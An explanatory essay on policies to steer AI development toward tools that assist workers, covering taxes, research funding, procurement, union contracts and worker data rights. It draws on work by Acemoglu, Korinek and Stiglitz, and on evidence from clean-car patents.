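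The United States can also influence invention directly, because many leading AI developers do their research there and benefit from its tax rules. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this may be necessary even if the government sets the right taxes on labor and capital. Developers receive only part of the value of what they invent, and years of favorable tax treatment have probably led them to specialize in automation. Correcting the taxes would stop firms from adopting too much automation, but developers would still find it easier to keep working on it than to change direction. They compare this with climate policy, where a carbon tax may not be enough if clean technology starts far behind. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend subsidizing the creation of new tasks for people and temporarily discouraging further research on automation, but they do not estimate how large either measure would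 need to be.

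## Can research policy and worker voice direct AI toward assisting people?

Taxes and immigration influence developers indirectly, by changing what workers cost. Governments can also try to change what developers invent more directly, by funding research, choosing what public services buy, or giving workers a say over technology. The argument for doing so is that developers and their customers profit from some automation that society would be better off without, so the market produces too much of it and too few tools that assist people.

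Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour at a profitable company and could earn $22 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $25. The company saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but the worker loses $8, so together they are $3 worse off. The company buys it anyway, because it doesn't bear the worker's loss. Economists call the worker's extra $8 a rent. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at jobs with high rents. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) describe a similar problem, using a model where specialized work is more productive but gives workers more bargaining power. Firms in the model choose technology that makes workers easier to replace, even if it is less efficient. Firms also give too little weight to the meaning and companionship that people get from their jobs, because these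 have no market price.

Managers may also prefer machines because machines are consistent and don't organize, according to VoxEU's *How AI can become pro-worker*. Developers then build what managers want to buy, and start-ups design products that the large AI companies might acquire. But for much of the 20th century, new tasks for people appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones, and labor's share of American income rose.

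In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans says that pollution is a clear example of a harm that the market leaves out, but that nobody has shown what it leaves out with AI. Rents are a partial answer. They justify slowing the automation of well-paid jobs at profitable companies, but they are a poor reason to slow it where employers can't fill their vacancies, because a robot that fills an empty post takes no rent from any worker. The market failure is therefore smaller in the jobs where an aging country has the worst shortages of workers.

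### When is steering better than redistribution?

If a government could move money between people at no cost, it should let developers build whatever produces the most and then share out the income. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this with a government that cannot transfer money at all. Such a government can help poorer people only by encouraging technology that raises their wages, and it should accept some loss of output to do so. Most real governments fall between these two cases.

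In one of their examples, output is

Y = (K/A)^A × (L/(1−A))^(1−A)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labor, and A is the share of tasks that machines do. Owners of capital receive a fraction A of output and workers receive the rest. If there are equal amounts of capital and labor, output is highest when machines do half the tasks. Setting that output at 100, the formula gives:

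| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 98 | 58.8 | 39.2 |
| 30% | 92.1 | 64.5 | 27.6 |
| 20% | 82.5 | 66.0 | 16.5 |

Cutting automation from 50% to 40% of tasks lowers output by only 2 units and raises workers' income by almost 9. If a government could transfer money without waste, it would do better to leave automation at 50% and move 10 units from owners to workers, leaving workers with 60 and owners with 40. But if a fifth of the money were lost in the transfer, raising workers' income to 58.8, as the cut does, would leave owners with 39, slightly less than they have under the cut. Further cuts soon bring larger overall losses. Going from 30% to 20% raises workers' income by only 1.5 and lowers owners' by 11.

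Steering AI a little toward assisting workers can be better than redistribution when the tax and welfare system is wasteful, or when voters won't support large transfers for long. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) argues that if AI raises some workers' pay and lowers others', taxing the first group and paying the second can leave everyone better off. Its model assumes people work the same amount whatever they earn, so the tax does no harm. The more people cut back their work in response to taxes, the stronger the case for steering.

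The newer version, *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), adds a second condition. As technology makes labor less valuable, the benefit of steering grows at first, but past a certain point it shrinks and redistribution becomes the better policy. The benefit may shrink because the same percentage raise adds less to workers' total pay when labor's share of national income is smaller. Raising all wages by 10% adds 5% of national income to workers' pay when that share is 50%, but only 0.5% when it is 5%.

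Aging also favors redistribution, because retirees don't earn wages. Higher pay helps them only if some of it goes into their pensions.

### Clean cars as a precedent

The best evidence that policy can redirect invention comes from cars. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. The researchers counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for combustion engines as dirty. They used the countries where each company had patented before 1986 to estimate the fuel prices that mattered to it. Hémous and colleagues later did the same for wages.

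A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Fuel prices differed between countries mostly because of taxes, so a carbon tax would probably shift patenting in the same direction. The fall in dirty patents is the more reliable result, because the effect on clean patents was small and indistinguishable from zero under one alternative statistical method.

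Companies also tended to stick with the technology they already knew. A company with 10% more past dirty patents filed about 5.6% more new dirty patents, but only 1.4% more clean ones. In a simulation with fuel prices held at their 2005 level, clean knowledge caught up with dirty knowledge only well after 2030. A permanent 40% price rise brought that forward to 2020. If AI developers are similarly attached to automation, that is a reason to act early. But *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2025) finds that clean technology can catch up without a "big push" if it can borrow enough from dirty technology. AI tools that assist people and AI that replaces them often use the same models, so developers may find it easier to switch than car makers did.

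Research subsidies had less effect than fuel prices. Aghion and colleagues found that subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents but were associated with more patents for making ordinary engines efficient. Most of the money was meant for energy efficiency, so inventors seem to have produced roughly what governments paid for. Similarly, a vague "AI for workers" program could produce slightly faster versions of existing office software, even if its aim was to create new tasks for people.

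Pollution is also much easier to measure than the replacement of workers. A liter of gasoline releases the same amount of carbon in any car, so a government can tax it without knowing who will burn it. The effect of software on workers depends on how the employer uses it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results, with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the underlying technology is much the same. A machine that replaces a 58-year-old clerk also does more harm than one that fills a job nobody wanted.

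### What governments could buy and fund

MIT Sloan's *AI needs to be more ‘pro-worker.’ These 5 policies can help* summarizes the 2023 memo in which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson first set out their proposals. The 2026 version has nine proposals and starts with health care and education, where governments are already the largest customers. American public insurance paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023. Spending 1% of that $2.1 trillion on AI tools for staff would amount to $21 billion, about seven times what the federal government invested each year in AI research between 2022 and 2024.

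Public money can change which software hospitals use. About 10% of American hospitals had electronic records before a 2009 law introduced payments for adopting them and penalties for not doing so. Within a decade, nearly all had them. But officials only had to check whether a hospital had the records, which is easier than checking whether software makes nurses more valuable.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that public insurance could cover more treatment by nurse practitioners who use AI tools, which would require looser rules on what nurse practitioners may do. The American Medical Association has resisted such changes for decades. Doctors would face more competition, but an aging country would get more care from the staff it has. The same approach could let experienced carers in nursing homes take on some work that now requires a nurse.

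Several tools that might assist workers already exist or are in development. Acemoglu and colleagues describe these:

| Tool | What it does | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers | Suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports | Reports reportedly take half as long |
| Search tool at the US patent office | Finds earlier inventions similar to a new one | Almost 80% of examiners had used some AI search by June 2024 |
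| Voice tool in a Chinese delivery app | Converts speech to text and back for couriers with hearing loss | Their customer reviews caught up with other couriers' |
| Teaching aid | Identifies what each student finds hard and suggests lessons | Still in development, with a first trial planned in India |

Only the delivery tool has a measured benefit for workers. Schneider's engineers who finish reports in half the time may get more interesting work, or the company may need fewer of them, and there are no data on their pay. The delivery tool is also the most relevant to an aging workforce. Many older people lose some hearing, sight or strength long before they lose their knowledge of a job, and a tool that compensates for the loss could help them keep working. A government that funded such tools could check whether the people using them stayed employed longer.

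Public research grants could also pay for better tests. Most benchmarks score a model working alone. Acemoglu and colleagues want more research on how people and AI work together, since some combinations do better than either alone and others do worse. Suppose nurses notice 70% of patients who are getting worse and software notices 80%. Testing the software alone would give a score of 80% however well nurses work with it. If nurses using the software notice 88%, the hospital has a good reason to keep both. If they notice only 76%, because they dismiss correct alarms, the hospital would do better to redesign the software or rely on it alone.

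A government could offer a prize for the largest improvement over the better of the two. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend prizes like those of DARPA, the American military's research agency, because the sponsor sets a goal and competitors choose the method. The prize's rules would still need to address staffing. Otherwise, a hospital could use the winning tool to employ half as many nurses.

Paying to train mechanics also enlarges the market for AI tools that need their skill, because an assistant for skilled mechanics sells only where there are skilled mechanics. This market size effect suggests that a country that lets training decline will get more software for untrained people.

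### Do workers with a say choose different technology?

Korinek and Stiglitz expect unions and works councils with influence to steer companies away from technology that makes their members replaceable. Acemoglu and colleagues want unions to help write the rules on AI, including limits on monitoring at work. Neither group tests whether giving workers this influence would change which tools companies choose.

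Some evidence on worker voice comes from Germany, where stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while those founded later did not. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies founded on either side of that date in a 2021 study. Worker representation had no detectable effect on wages or the labor share, and it did not discourage investment in capital such as machines. If anything, companies with worker representatives invested more. The study did not separate machines that replace workers from those that assist them, and representatives with a third of the seats can be outvoted.

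Union contracts can set more specific rules. Under the agreement that Hollywood screenwriters won in 2023, a writer could use AI with the company's consent, but the company could not require it, and AI-generated text could not reduce the writer's credit. These terms encourage the use of AI as an assistant. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts kept a ban on fully automated equipment in their 2025 contract, but the ban does not encourage the use of machines that assist them.

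Both unions had gone on strike while employers still needed their members. Hyundai's union was in a similar position and won only a promise of information about new technology, so bargaining power does not guarantee control over machines. Such clauses also expire and cover one group of employers. They affect what those employers use far more than what developers invent.

### Tools that learn from the people they assist

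Schneider's assistant learned to draft maintenance reports from reports that engineers had written. If the engineers correct its drafts, those corrections could be used to train a later version that doesn't need them. A tool that assists workers today may therefore produce the data needed to replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues write that "few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them", and they propose giving workers legal rights over their expertise.

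Individual rights would probably not be enough. A developer that needs examples of good reports can buy them from whichever engineer asks for the least, and each engineer who refuses will expect others to accept. A union could bargain for all the engineers, either to stop the employer from using the data for automation or to get a share of the earnings. Even then, a developer might collect similar data in a country without such rules. The engineers would have some income from their expertise but might still lose their jobs.

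### Can officials predict which tools will assist?

Gans argues that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do to jobs. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, because the effect depends on millions of separate business decisions. Gans also sees a contradiction in what Acemoglu and colleagues want, which is for AI to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Teaching everyone to read made literacy less of an advantage, but few people would call that bad for workers.

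In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, when firms cannot easily use capital in place of labor, better machines raise wages relative to the return on capital. Tools that make workers more productive have the opposite effect, because firms need fewer hours of work when each hour produces more. An official who subsidized every tool labeled an assistant could therefore reduce the pay of the people the subsidy was meant to help.

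Acemoglu's partial reply in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) is that competing companies and scientists are better than officials at trying out new methods, but the market can still push all of them in the wrong direction. A government then only has to correct the direction. This works for clean energy, where fuel prices changed what companies invented without officials choosing a car design. For AI, it depends on paying for results that officials can observe, such as whether older staff stay in their jobs, rather than judging products in advance.

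Foreign competition is another difficulty. If one country's insurers buy tools that assist clerks while foreign insurers cut costs further by replacing theirs, the domestic insurers may lose customers. Developers face the same risk because they sell to buyers everywhere. Nursing homes and schools are much less exposed, because a resident in Osaka needs care in Osaka, and these services are often publicly funded. A government can therefore ask for tools that assist staff in those places without worrying that the work will move abroad.

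### If AI does every task better

Steering AI toward assisting people would achieve little if AI could soon outperform people at everything, because no task would be left where a person adds much. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is a distant prospect, and say it would be foolish to plan as though it were certain. Their warning about planning is sounder than their view that the prospect is distant, since AI agents at Anthropic, for example, already work many more hours than employees do.

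Korinek accepts that steering AI may only delay the replacement of workers. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, he recommends encouraging AI that assists workers now while building other sources of income for later. One would be a "Seed Universal Income", a payment to everyone that starts small and grows as work's share of the country's income falls.

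The time needed to redirect AI may be a bigger problem than the theory suggests. In the simulation for cars, clean technology took about fifteen years to catch up, even when fuel prices rose 40%, and hospitals took most of a decade to adopt electronic records under strong financial pressure. AI may be able to do most office work long before a research program of that length has any effect. There is probably more time for care work, because it is harder to automate.
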